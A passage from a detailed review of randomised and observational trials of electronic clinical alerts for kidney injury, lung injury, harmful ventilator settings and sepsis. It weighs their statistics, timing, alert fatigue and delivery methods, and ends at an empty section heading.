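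The trial enrolled 180 patients, 101 of them (56%) in intensive care. Over the next week, 42% of patients with an early consultation developed kidney injury, compared with 36% under usual care (p = 0.47). The primary outcome, peak change in creatinine, favoured usual care by an adjusted 0.08 mg/dl (standard error 0.07). The implied 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 mg/dl in favour of early consultation to 0.22 mg/dl in favour of usual care. In the ICU patients, the difference was 0.10 mg/dl, also in favour of usual care (p = 0.37).

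The trial was too small to detect a change in deaths or dialysis, but its results rule out the 0.35 mg/dl improvement that Churpek and colleagues designed it to find. It is weaker evidence against prediction in general, because the score was only one part of the intervention. Clinicians followed the specialists' recommendations less often in the early consultation group than under usual care. One likely reason is that clinicians giving usual care had often asked for the advice, whereas those in the early consultation group received unrequested advice about patients whose creatinine was still normal.

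## Alerts for acute lung injury and harmful ventilator settings

A ventilator alert can include the exact setting to change, and staff can change it in seconds, whereas with most kidney injury alerts, doctors had to work out what to do next. The evidence for acting is also stronger, since a large trial published in 2000 found that ventilating patients with smaller breaths reduces deaths from ARDS.

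Hardly any randomised trials have tested alerts for acute lung injury (ALI) or harmful ventilator settings. The only completed randomised trial of an ALI alert seems to be one in operating rooms, where anaesthetists who received the alert used breaths about a tenth smaller. The trial had 100 patients, too few to show whether the smaller breaths helped them. In adult intensive care, randomised trials have tested prompts in the ordering screen and computer advice on ventilator settings, but neither clearly improved the main measure of ventilation.

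### Flagging a patient or a setting

Software can flag patients who may have lung injury, usually from a low oxygen ratio and the wording of the X-ray report. It can also flag ventilator settings that may cause lung injury.

The software only has to compare a number from the ventilator with a limit to flag a setting. It rarely gets the number wrong, but the limit may not suit the patient. For example, small breaths let carbon dioxide build up in the blood, which can be dangerous for someone with a head injury.

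The limits apply to the size of each breath (the tidal volume) or to one of several pressures:

- *peak pressure*, the highest pressure during a breath, which includes the force needed to push air through the tube and airways
- *plateau pressure*, the pressure once air stops flowing at the end of a breath in, which better reflects the strain on the lungs
- *PEEP* (positive end-expiratory pressure), which the ventilator maintains between breaths to keep the lungs open
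- *driving pressure*, the plateau pressure minus PEEP

The right tidal volume depends on the patient's predicted body weight, which doctors calculate from height and sex because these determine the size of the lungs. Being overweight does not make them bigger. The standard formulas, with height in centimetres and weight in kilograms, are:

men: 50 + 0.91 × (height − 152.4)

women: 45.5 + 0.91 × (height − 152.4)

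A hypothetical woman who is 160 cm tall and weighs 85 kg has a predicted body weight of 45.5 + 0.91 × 7.6, or 52.4 kg, so a breath of 6 ml per kg is 314 ml. A doctor who used her actual weight would choose 510 ml, which is 9.7 ml per kg of predicted weight. A round 500 ml would be 9.5 ml per kg. For a man who is 180 cm tall, the same 500 ml would be only 6.7 ml per kg, close to the target.

Staff can easily overlook this error because 500 ml looks like a normal setting. Software can catch it easily if the recorded height is correct, but a 10 cm mistake in the height moves the target by 55 ml.

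### The Mayo Clinic's detector and ventilator alert

*Validation of an electronic surveillance system for acute lung injury* (2009) tested a detector on 3,795 consecutive patients in nine ICUs at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. The detector identified 96% of the 325 patients who developed acute lung injury, with a specificity of 89%. These figures imply about 310 correct alerts and 380 false ones.

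The positive predictive value ranged from 24% in the heart-lung transplant ICU to 64% in the medical ICU. If the detector's sensitivity and specificity were the same in both units, an ALI prevalence of about 3.5% in the transplant unit and 17% in the medical unit would produce this difference. The software may also have made more mistakes in the transplant unit, where heart failure and recent surgery can produce oxygen levels and X-rays similar to those seen in ALI.

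Clinicians had recorded ALI in only 86 of the 325 patients (26.5%). Some may have suspected it without writing it down, but an alert was still much more likely to give staff new information here than in the Vanderbilt sepsis trial. The median tidal volume was 9.2 ml per kg in patients without a recorded diagnosis and 8.0 ml per kg in the others. Even with a diagnosis, the median was a third above the 6 ml per kg target, so recognising ALI was not enough to bring tidal volumes down to the target.

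The same hospital then tried an alert about the ventilator itself. *Limiting ventilator-induced lung injury through individual electronic medical record surveillance* (2011), by Herasevich and colleagues, compared the eight months before the alert with the 12 months after it in three ICUs. According to Pierson's *Electronic Surveillance of Ventilator Settings and Airway Pressures*, the alert required signs of ALI, a set tidal volume above 8 ml per kg, and either a plateau pressure above 30 cm of water or a peak pressure above 35. If these conditions lasted an hour, the software paged a senior trainee doctor and the respiratory therapist, the specialist who adjusts the ventilator in American hospitals. The therapist was expected to go to the bedside and check.

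Average exposure to potentially harmful ventilator settings fell from 40.6 hours before the alert to 26.9 hours afterwards (p < 0.05), but mortality and length of stay did not change. The study included 186 patients with acute lung injury before the alert and 304 afterwards. The software sent 111 alerts, of which the investigators judged 65 (59%) to be correct.

The whole reduction in exposure is hard to attribute to the alert. If the averages cover all the patients, 304 people had an average of 13.7 fewer hours of exposure each, or about 4,200 hours in total. To account for all of that, each correct alert would have had to prevent 64 hours of harmful settings. Therapists who received a page may have become more careful with other patients too, but practice may also have been improving for other reasons. The statistical evidence is also weak, because exposure varied so much between patients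 that a simple test on these averages gives a p-value of about 0.05.

Pierson also objects to the use of peak pressure, which accounted for 53 of the 65 correct alerts, because a narrowed airway can raise it without any extra strain on the lungs. However, small breaths were already common at the Mayo Clinic, so an alert might have more effect at a hospital where they are less common.

### Alerts that clinicians mostly ignored

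In *An alert tool to promote lung protective ventilation*, Knighton, Kuttler and colleagues (2022) followed an alert for a year from December 2019 in 13 ICUs at Intermountain Healthcare, a hospital network based in Utah. When a patient had a low oxygen ratio and an X-ray report that suggested ARDS, the software checked whether the ventilator settings already followed the hospital's protocols. It alerted doctors and other senior clinicians only if the settings did not, which avoided an estimated 41% of messages.

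Clinicians followed 48% of the recommendations, usually within two hours, but the proportion depended heavily on what the software recommended.

| Recommendation | Times sent | Followed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the combination of PEEP and oxygen | 1,918 | 71.5% |
| Reduce the tidal volume | 244 | 16.0% |
| Order the computerised ventilation and oxygen protocols | 608 | 5.9% |

The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these changes the alert caused. Staff adjust oxygen often and would probably have made many of the PEEP and oxygen changes anyway. The low figure for tidal volume is more informative because, even if the alert caused every reduction, five in six recommendations to lower tidal volume had no prompt effect.

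The researchers' counting method may partly explain this result. The software produced an average of 6.3 messages each time it found a patient with possible ARDS and unsuitable settings, so one oversized breath could count as several ignored recommendations. The alert also went to the clinicians who order ventilation, although respiratory therapists usually adjust the machine.

Of the 22 alert recipients who answered a survey, none thought the alert had shortened the time to diagnosis, although about a third found it useful for ventilator decisions. The alert was also not very accurate. Among 73 patients whose diagnoses experts had reviewed, 62% of those the software flagged had ARDS, but it also flagged about two thirds of those without ARDS.

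### A page to the anaesthetist

The randomised trial in operating rooms ran at the University of Michigan from July 2010 to February 2011. The researchers had earlier found that patients with acute lung injury received breaths averaging 8.5 ml per kg during anaesthesia. Even patients given small breaths in intensive care often received larger ones in the operating room.

At the start of each anaesthetic, software looked for adults whose average or latest oxygen ratio, from blood tests in the previous two days, was below 300, and randomised them to an alert or usual care. For patients in the alert group, it calculated a tidal volume of 6 ml per kg from the recorded height. It then paged the anaesthetist that the oxygen ratio was consistent with ALI, with the recommended volume "if this patient has ALI" and a website for the recommended PEEP and oxygen. The anaesthetist could ignore the alert.

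The researchers analysed 50 patients in each group.

| Outcome | Alert | Usual care | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume per kg of predicted weight | 7.19 ml | 7.97 ml | 0.040 or 0.058 |
| Tidal volume | 458 ml | 508 ml | 0.033 |
| Average excess over the recommended volume | 67 ml | 117 ml | 0.046 |
| Patients who received less than 6.5 ml per kg | 17 | 8 | 0.065 |

The first row is the primary outcome, and whether it is statistically significant depends on the test. The p-value is 0.040 with the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the patients' ranks, and 0.058 with the t-test, which compares averages. The researchers reasonably preferred the Mann–Whitney test because the data were not quite normally distributed, but they had based their sample size on a t-test. The t-test result implies a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of about 1.6 ml per kg to almost no difference. Tidal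 volumes also varied about twice as much between patients as the researchers had assumed, so the estimate was less precise than planned.

The researchers excluded another 22 patients after randomisation because the computer had not captured their ventilator data. An alert is unlikely to cause missing recordings, so this probably did not bias the comparison much. But the p-values were so close to 0.05 that including these patients could have made the result clearly significant or clearly non-significant.

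The alert probably led to smaller breaths, since all four comparisons differed in that direction. It closed about 40% of the gap between usual care and the target of 6 ml per kg. But two thirds of patients in the alert group still received 6.5 ml per kg or more.

Tidal volume changed, but PEEP did not differ between the groups. This may be because the message contained the tidal volume, whereas anaesthetists had to visit a website to find the recommended PEEP. The researchers suggest another explanation, that anaesthetists were wary of PEEP because it can lower blood pressure.

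Many of these patients may not have had ALI. The software did not use X-rays, and in the researchers' earlier work only 242 (19%) of 1,286 anaesthetised patients with a low oxygen ratio met the full definition. The researchers argue that smaller breaths could also help prevent lung injury, so an alert for a patient without ALI may still be useful.

Deaths, strokes, heart attacks and days on a ventilator after surgery did not differ between the groups, but the trial was far too small to detect a realistic change in any of them. The same reduction in breath size might matter more in intensive care, where patients often spend days on a ventilator, than in an operating room, where they spend hours. It might also be harder to achieve, because ICU patients may already receive smaller breaths. Across 49 hospitals where researchers were preparing a trial of small breaths, newly ventilated patients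 started on an average of 7.1 ml per kg, slightly less than the Michigan patients received with the alert.

### Changing the order instead of sending an alert

The largest randomised trial on this problem tested prompts in the electronic record. Kerlin, Small and colleagues (2021), in *Implementing nudges to promote utilization of low tidal volume ventilation (INPUT)*, describe three of them:

- a default order, in which the software filled in a tidal volume of 6 ml per kg and the clinician could change it with one click
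- a justification for the order, in which a clinician who entered more than 6.5 ml per kg had to type a reason before continuing
- a justification in the ventilator chart, in which a respiratory therapist who recorded more than 6.5 ml per kg had to do the same

The default order is not an alert, because it sends no message and does not depend on the patient's condition. It takes effect before the clinician chooses a setting. The justifications are closer to alerts because they interrupt the clinician with a message, but they are triggered by what the clinician types rather than by a sign of illness. None of the three prompts required the software to detect ARDS. This avoids false diagnoses, but the prompts therefore applied to many patients for whom the benefit of low tidal volumes is less certain. In a Dutch trial of 961 ICU patients without ARDS, low and intermediate tidal volumes led to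 the same median number of days alive and off the ventilator.

The trial ran in 12 ICUs at five University of Pennsylvania hospitals from February 2021 to May 2023. Every three months, two more ICUs started using one of the order prompts, and each added the therapist prompt six months later. The primary outcome was the share of the first 72 hours of ventilation that a patient spent on a tidal volume of 6.5 ml per kg or less.

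*Nudging implementation of low tidal volume ventilation* (Kerlin, Harhay and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 4,412 patients. Adjusted average adherence ranged from 47.1% to 57.8% across the study groups. None of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The trial does not rule out a modest effect. The highest and lowest figures differ by nearly 11 percentage points, or about eight hours out of 72, a worthwhile gain if the prompts caused it. But Kerlin and colleagues had planned for 8,000 episodes of ventilation, and even that many would have given slightly less than 80% power to detect a gain of 15 points. Usual care in several of the ICUs also already included a daily dashboard that identified patients with ARDS and prompted doctors to use small breaths.

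Many patients also started ventilation before an order prompt could reach them. The registry record reproduced by Syfrah lists 7,342 enrolled patients, far more than in the primary analysis. The protocol excluded patients from that analysis if a clinician had ordered ventilation before they reached the ICU, for example in the emergency department.

Changing practice in the emergency department may therefore achieve more. When one academic hospital made small breaths the standard there, their use rose from 46.8% to 96.2% of patients. That study compared two periods without randomisation and tested a department-wide protocol, so it does not show that a prefilled order would work as well.

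The effect of the Pennsylvania prompts varied between ICUs. The researchers interviewed clinicians to find out why, and PAIR Center's *Implementing Nudges to Promote Utilization of Low Tidal Volume Ventilation (INPUT) Study* summarises their explanations. Less experienced clinicians may rely more on prompts, while experienced ones have settled habits. Units where doctors and respiratory therapists work closely together may find it easier to change practice. The pandemic may have made everyone more familiar with small breaths. These explanations are sensible, but the interviews cannot show which is right.

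### Pressure alerts and higher mortality in Vienna

*Using a clinical decision support system to reduce excess driving pressure* (Burger-Klepp, Maleczek and colleagues, 2025) reports the ALARM study, which tested an alert on driving pressure in six ICUs at the Medical University of Vienna. The study enrolled ventilated patients who did not have ARDS but were at high risk of it. The researchers first observed 230 patients under usual care, then switched on the alert and enrolled 242 more, so patients were not randomised. Because of Covid-19, the study paused for almost 16 months between the two phases.

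The alert appeared at the bottom of the screen in the patient's record if the median driving pressure over four hours exceeded 14 millibars (about 14 cm of water). Doctors and head nurses also received regular reports that ranked the ICUs by how well they had reduced excess pressure, so any change could be due to the alert, the rankings or both.

| Outcome | Usual care | Alert and rankings | p-value |
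|---|---|---|---|
| Excess driving pressure, assisted breathing | 0.28 mbar | 0.14 mbar | 0.012 |
| Excess driving pressure, controlled breathing | 0.37 mbar | 0.32 mbar | 0.53 |
| Progressed to ARDS | 7 (3%) | 4 (2%) | 0.49 |
| Died in the ICU | 23 (10%) | 36 (15%) | 0.14 |
| Died within 28 days | 25 (11%) | 44 (18%) | 0.034 |

In assisted breathing, the ventilator adds to the patient's own effort, while in controlled breathing it does all the work of breathing. Excess pressure is the average amount by which readings exceeded 14.9 millibars, with lower readings counted as zero.

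Excess driving pressure halved in assisted breathing, but it was already tiny. Under usual care, driving pressure averaged 9.4 millibars in assisted breathing and 12.1 in controlled breathing, both well below the limit. Most patients were already on safe settings, so the alert had little to correct.

Burger-Klepp and colleagues think the intervention is unlikely to have caused the higher mortality, for several reasons. Progression to ARDS was no more common with the alert, and the difference in ICU deaths was not significant. More patients in the alert phase had come to the ICU with breathing problems (22% against 11%), probably because two temporary wards had taken such patients during the usual-care phase. After adjustment for severity of illness, the difference in 28-day mortality was no longer significant.

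Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Only 11 patients progressed to ARDS, too few to show much. The ICU deaths are not really evidence against a causal link, because the alert group had 13 more of them, most of its 19 additional deaths by day 28. The adjustment cannot have removed much of the difference, since the two groups had almost the same average severity score. The researchers acknowledge that the higher p-value could reflect greater uncertainty.

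The change in the type of patient is a much better explanation for the higher mortality than harm from the alert. An average reduction of 0.14 millibars in excess pressure seems too small to raise mortality by seven percentage points. The alert might have caused harm in another way, such as by leading staff to use deeper sedation to bring the pressure down. Patients in the alert phase spent longer in controlled breathing (a median of 30 hours against 19), but sicker lungs could explain that too. Randomising patients would have largely avoided this uncertainty. Philips, which makes the record system that displayed the alert, funded the study.

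### Continuous advice from a model of the patient

Some systems advise continuously instead of waiting for a setting to cross a limit. *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a physiological-model/digital twin-based decision* tested one such system, Beacon Care, in three ICUs in Britain, France and Austria between March 2020 and May 2021. The software uses measurements of breathing, blood gases and lung mechanics to fit a mathematical model to each patient. It then simulates different ventilator settings and suggests changes that balance the risks.

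Staff connected the system to all 95 patients, who had ARDS, but could see its advice for only half of them. Average driving pressure, the primary outcome, was 0.34 cm of water lower with the advice (95% confidence interval 2.22 lower to 1.54 higher, p = 0.72). The researchers had hoped for a reduction of 2 cm, which is just inside that interval. They could measure the primary outcome in only 67 patients, partly because some spent the whole period on a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body.

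Clinicians followed about 60% of the advice and changed some settings more often. They adjusted the breathing rate a median of 2.3 times a day with the advice and 0.9 times without it. Low uptake is therefore a poor explanation for the result, unlike at Intermountain. The advice may have been too similar to what the doctors were already doing to lower the pressure.

Patients in the advice group had better oxygenation during assisted breathing (p = 0.037), but this was one of more than a dozen secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many. The advice group had fewer days alive and off the ventilator (a median of 37.5 against 49 out of 90), although this difference could easily be due to chance.

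A trial in children had a more encouraging result. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, reports that researchers randomised 248 children with ARDS to usual care or to a computer tool that recommended ventilator changes to protect the lungs and the diaphragm, the main breathing muscle. Weaning, the final stage of coming off the ventilator, took a median of 0.09 days (about two hours) with the tool and 1.04 days (about 25 hours) without it. This suggests that computer advice can help when it covers the whole course of ventilation, including when to reduce support. The trial does not show whether an alert that only warns of large breaths would help.

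### A withdrawn trial and two new ones

Northwestern University in Chicago planned a trial that would have directly tested an ARDS alert in intensive care (NCT03051139), but the investigators withdrew it before enrolling any patients. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Strategy to Improve Implementation of LTVV for Patients w/ ARDS*, software would have identified patients with ARDS and a member of the study team would have paged their doctors. The team would also have prepared an order for ventilation with small breaths for a doctor to sign, and sent doctors feedback on their own practice.

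The trial would probably not have settled the question. It was designed to randomise four ICU services in one hospital, two to the alert and two to usual care, but Hemming and Taljaard consider four per arm the minimum workable even in theory. Respiratory therapists also moved between the units, which could have caused contamination.

The use of protective settings, which these systems are meant to improve, is still inconsistent, according to *Determinants of Adoption of a Mechanical Ventilation Dashboard in Intensive Care* (October 2026).

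A University of Minnesota trial (NCT06895148) is testing a redesigned ventilator order in ten hospitals. DecenTrialz's *Improving Lung-Protective Ventilation* listed it as recruiting in September 2026, with a target of 1,500 patients. The new order calculates predicted body weight automatically, prompts staff to measure the patient's height if it is missing, and simplifies the choice of ventilator modes. Hospitals in the intervention group use it for nine months before the others adopt it. According to TrialX, the researchers randomised hospitals because each hospital controls its own order.

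According to Syfrah, the primary outcome is whether the first tidal volume staff record is 8 ml per kg or less. This is a much easier target than the 6.5 ml per kg in Pennsylvania, and many patients probably meet it already. The trial could show whether a better order prevents the worst errors, such as the 500 ml breath for a woman of 160 cm, but a good result would not mean that most patients receive 6 ml per kg.

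The Chinese trial REALVENT will test actual alerts. Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time algorithm-driven ventilation feedback*, plan to randomise 208 patients in nine ICUs. The software will read the ventilator's signals directly, so alerts will not be delayed until someone charts a setting. For 72 hours, it will alert bedside staff when tidal volume, driving pressure or mechanical power (the energy delivered to the lungs each minute) reaches a limit. Staff will also receive summaries every four hours and a daily report. The registry record reproduced by Syfrah lists the trial as not yet recruiting.

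The trial's primary outcome is how often patients meet four safety limits at once, including a tidal volume below 8 ml per kg. Deaths and days off the ventilator are secondary outcomes, and 208 patients are too few to detect a realistic change in mortality. The researchers will randomise individual patients, so contamination between the groups is possible. A remote team will also review the daily reports, so the trial will not show how well the alerts work alone.

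## Whether alerts tell clinicians something new and whether they act

A correct alert can improve care only if staff did not already know about the problem and if they act on it. Sepsis alerts often reach staff who already suspect sepsis. Newer prediction models can warn staff hours earlier, but most of their alerts are false, and an early warning may leave staff with nothing obvious to do. Alerts for kidney injury and ventilator settings are more likely to tell staff something new, but in most trials staff changed little in response.

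### Why software can trail the bedside

Even when the software works perfectly, an alert can arrive after the doctor has acted. For example, an ICU nurse might find at 08:00 that a patient is hot and breathing fast, and tell the doctor, who orders blood cultures and an antibiotic at 08:20. The nurse spends the next 20 minutes drawing blood and setting up a drip, then enters the temperature at 08:40. The software sends an alert within seconds, but this is 20 minutes after the doctor ordered treatment.

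An emergency doctor who used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis warning, made the same point, telling interviewers that the system "can't help you with what it can't see", according to Popular Science's *Sepsis sneaks up on thousands Americans every year*.

Late charting can mislead researchers too. The nurse in the example would probably record the temperature as taken at 08:00. A researcher who later ran the software on the stored record would conclude that the software could have been 20 minutes ahead of the doctor. Studies that log each alert as it happens avoid this error.

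Kidney injury is different because the laboratory sends creatinine results to the software and the doctors at the same time. The software adds a comparison with earlier results. A lung injury detector similarly combines a blood gas with an X-ray report. Rough measures of what staff already knew are consistent with this. In the Vanderbilt sepsis trial, 48% of patients were on antibiotics when the alert went off. In ELAIA-1, doctors recorded kidney injury for 63% of patients without a visible alert, and at the Mayo Clinic they had recorded acute lung injury in only 26.5% of cases. These figures measure different things, since a doctor can recognise a condition without recording it, but alerts for lung injury seem the most likely to tell doctors something new.

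F. Perry Wilson, who led the ELAIA trials, takes a similar view of why alerts disappoint. In a talk on alert theory, *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients* (2025), the first possibility he listed was that the clinician "already knows what is wrong with the patient".

### Models that learn from doctors' orders

A prediction model can appear to detect sepsis early when it is partly detecting a doctor's suspicion. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the original sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the order can raise the model's score only after a doctor has acted.

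Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a 2024 evaluation of the original model by Kamran and colleagues. The model's AUROC was 0.62, but it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the evaluators counted only predictions made before treatment began.

Doctors' orders also affect which predictions count as correct. To find septic patients in medical records, researchers usually look for organ dysfunction together with orders for a culture and antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis but no doctor suspected it, the record has no such orders and researchers count the patient as not septic. An alert about that patient would be the most useful kind, but researchers would score it as false. A model trained on these labels partly predicts when doctors will suspect sepsis.

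Epic released a redesigned model in 2022, and Dutta and colleagues tested it silently on 198,494 hospital visits at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the Boston area. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the model was no less accurate when they counted only predictions made before the first culture or antibiotic order. This was a weak test, because they had already timed sepsis from the first culture or antibiotic, which left few later predictions to remove. When they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This fits poorly with their conclusion that the model stayed accurate before doctors recognised sepsis. But its precision rose in the same analysis, so the lower AUROC may partly reflect a different mix of patients.

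Overall sensitivity can exaggerate what an alert adds to clinicians' own judgement. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* describes another model, which identified 97.5% of septic patients for whom staff ordered sepsis screening within 30 minutes of triage, and 76% of the other septic patients. Half of its correct predictions were for patients whom staff were already checking.

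Detecting a clinician's suspicion can be useful. CONCERN deliberately detects nurses' worry because the doctor may not know about it. The alert is redundant when it goes back to the person who had the suspicion.

### How often an alert comes first

The table compares several measurements of alert timing. The figures for Epic's original model come from *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, and those for ICUGuardian, an AI agent that monitors ICU patients, come from *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026).

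| System and setting | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original Epic model, two emergency departments | Median lead over sepsis onset | 0 minutes |
| Redesigned Epic model, four American health systems | Median lead over the first culture, lactate or antibiotic order | 1.4 to 7.1 hours |
| Redesigned Epic model, Mass General Brigham | Median lead over sepsis onset | 3.4 hours |
| Triage model, emergency departments | Septic patients identified one hour before an antibiotic order | 68% |
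| Triage model, emergency departments | Septic patients identified three hours before an antibiotic order | 36% |
| ICUGuardian, intensive care | Reviewed alerts that came before treatment | 44 of 46 |

The lead times for the redesigned Epic model look useful, but they apply only to patients whom it correctly identified in advance. Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of septic patients and discarded predictions made after the reference time, so cases in which the doctor acted first seem to be excluded instead of counting as negative lead times. The alerts were also live at all four health systems, so they could influence when doctors acted. If an alert at 10:00 prompts a doctor to order cultures at 11:00, the measured lead time is an hour, even if the doctor would have ordered them at 11:10 without the alert.

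The silent test at Mass General Brigham avoids that last problem. But at the threshold that gave a median lead of 3.4 hours, the model flagged 21% of all visits, and only about one in nine of the flagged patients had sepsis.

None of these Epic figures covers timing in ICUs, and the model predicts sepsis less well there. Dutta and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in ICUs. They explain that ICU patients have a higher and more uniform risk of sepsis, and many already have abnormal readings or early organ dysfunction, so the model has fewer differences between patients to detect.

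The ICUGuardian result is more encouraging for intensive care. Three doctors rated the timing of the 46 alerts, and 114 of their 138 ratings (82.6%) were favourable. On average, they rated the alert times slightly higher than the times at which treatment had started (3.70 against 3.49). But 46 alerts is a small sample, and the clinicians treating these patients apparently never received the alerts. Those clinicians may have already recognised the problem and chosen to wait.

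Live alerts performed worse in a children's ICU in Michigan. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* reports that sepsis alerts went off more than twice as often as desirable, and that many came after bedside staff had already identified severe sepsis. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the alerts.

Earlier alerts can create a different problem. *Tempo* (2025) describes two successive sepsis tools from the same developers. Clinicians found the first largely redundant because most of the patients it identified were already under observation or treatment for sepsis. The second predicted sepsis before it appeared, but clinicians liked it less and changed treatment less often. This was probably because patients still looked stable when the alert arrived and the hospital had not established what staff should do next. An alert has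 to arrive after there is something to treat but before the doctor has noticed it, and in an ICU that interval may be short.

### How redundant alerts hide a benefit

Redundant alerts also make a trial much less able to detect an effect. Of the 442 patients Hooper and colleagues studied, only 61 (14%) were septic and not yet on antibiotics, and these were the patients most likely to benefit.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that alerts led to earlier treatment for all 61 patients and cut their mortality by five percentage points. If the other 381 patients gained nothing, mortality in the whole trial would fall by 5 × 61 ÷ 442, or about 0.7 points. With baseline mortality of 10%, a trial would need about 29,000 patients per arm for an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a two-sided test at the 5% level. At Vanderbilt's enrolment rate, one ICU would take more than 40 years to enrol enough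 patients.

The table shows how the number changes if the software alerts staff about fewer patients. Every row uses an assumed mortality of 10% under usual care, although the rate would probably be higher among septic patients.

| Patients in the trial | Septic and not on antibiotics | Fall in overall mortality | Patients needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who met the rule | 61 of 442 (14%) | 0.7 points | 29,000 |
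| Only those not on antibiotics | 61 of 231 (26%) | 1.3 points | 7,600 |
| Only septic patients not on antibiotics | 61 of 61 (100%) | 5 points | 430 |

Software can easily apply the restriction in the middle row, because antibiotic orders are already in the record. Suppressing alerts for patients who already have an antibiotic order would cut the required sample by almost three quarters and the number of messages to doctors by about half, but it would also miss patients on the wrong antibiotic. Software can't apply the restriction in the last row, because that would require identifying which patients were septic.

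All of this assumes that staff always respond. If the alert led to earlier treatment for only half of the 61 patients, the overall fall in mortality would halve again, and the trial in the first row would need about 117,000 patients per arm.

### How many messages staff receive

Each alert competes with many others for clinicians' attention. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites an estimate that critical care patients generate about 100 electronic record alerts a day. Monitors and other devices add their own alarms. *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate* found a median of 119 alarms per patient per day in eight ICUs at a Berlin hospital. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one about every six minutes.

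Sepsis models could add substantially to the number of alerts. Wong and colleagues calculate that a hospital would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts from the redesigned Epic model for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the total, but most of the remaining alerts were false.

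The usual way of reporting accuracy hides part of this burden. Researchers often take each patient's highest score before sepsis and check whether that patient became septic. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found that counting every score separately lowered the positive predictive value from 14.5% to 4% and the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.62. The lower figures are closer to what a doctor would experience if every high score triggered an alert.

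Clinicians ignore most alerts of this kind. The same qualitative study cites rates of ignored alerts as high as 96%, though not for intensive care specifically. It also cites a large health system where staff treating inpatients received 53,106 interrupting alerts a month and spent about 71 hours on them. That is roughly five seconds per alert, which is hardly enough time to reconsider a patient's treatment.

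Published response rates in intensive care are for individual alerts and vary widely. Doctors replied to 84% of first alerts at Vanderbilt, while clinicians at Intermountain followed 16% of recommendations to reduce tidal volume. A high rate of ignored alerts isn't always a failure, because doctors are right to dismiss redundant or false alerts.

### The evidence on alert fatigue

Alert fatigue means that people pay less attention to alerts as they receive more of them. This is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys of clinicians.

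In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. The ELAIA-1 alert also appeared when clinicians opened the chart. Some participants reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so a survey could record little fatigue in a hospital where staff ignore every alert.

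Researchers at the Mayo Clinic tested whether ICU clinicians acknowledged sepsis alerts faster in the patient record than by text page. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* reports that too few clinicians acknowledged the alerts for the researchers to tell. The four participants who gave further comments blamed alert fatigue, interruptions and information overload. Their views may not be typical, because they were so few and had all chosen to attend a follow-up lunch.

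Low accuracy could also explain why clinicians ignore alerts, even without fatigue. If only one message in 25 is correct, even a well-rested doctor has good reason to ignore most of them. Removing other alerts from the system should improve the response to a sepsis alert if volume is the problem, but it won't help much if the problem is accuracy. A trial could settle this by randomising how many unrelated alerts clinicians receive, but none of the trials of sepsis, kidney or lung alerts did so.

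### Pagers, pop-ups and passive displays

*Testing modes of computerized sepsis alert notification delivery systems*, a small randomised trial at the Mayo Clinic, provides the most direct evidence on how to reach ICU clinicians. Median times to acknowledgement did not differ significantly between pager alerts and alerts on the record screen. However, clinicians acknowledged a quarter of paged alerts within six minutes, while it took 71 minutes for them to acknowledge a quarter of screen alerts. Paging probably does reach some clinicians much sooner, although treatment was not completed any earlier.

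The researchers had planned the trial around an average acknowledgement time of 13 minutes, but the times they observed were far longer. One alert went unacknowledged for 34 hours, although clinicians may have seen alerts well before they logged in to acknowledge them.

The trial also found no difference in fatigue, but it was very unlikely to detect one. The 23 clinicians received about two study alerts each, and the questionnaire measured how tired they felt after a shift, not how they responded to alerts.

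TREWS alerts clinicians more quietly, with an icon on the patient list that they can open when they are ready. According to Popular Science, its lead developer, Suchi Saria, worried that clinicians would ignore it, but they responded to 89% of alerts. In interviews, they said it was less irritating than the rule-based alert it replaced. Saria and Johns Hopkins stand to earn money from the system, and its evaluation did not randomise patients. A high response rate also doesn't show that an alert changes treatment, since clinicians responded to the Vanderbilt alert nearly as often and it had no detectable effect on care.

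The randomised trials give no clear reason to prefer pop-up alerts to passive displays. The newborn heart-rate score and CONCERN were both passive displays, and mortality was lower with each, while the pop-ups in ELAIA-1 changed care only slightly. But the passive display on the Virginia heart ward had no detectable benefit. These systems also differed in what they detected. A passive display may work when staff have time to look for a trend, but it seems a poor choice for a dangerous ventilator setting that someone should correct immediately.

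The action requested may matter more than how the alert is delivered. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, a pooled analysis, links kidney alerts to more specialist consultations, more recorded diagnoses and less use of NSAIDs, all of which are simple for a doctor to arrange. The alert in *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* named the drugs to reconsider, and doctors stopped more of them. Neither result shows that patients benefited.

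### Nurses, pharmacists and response teams

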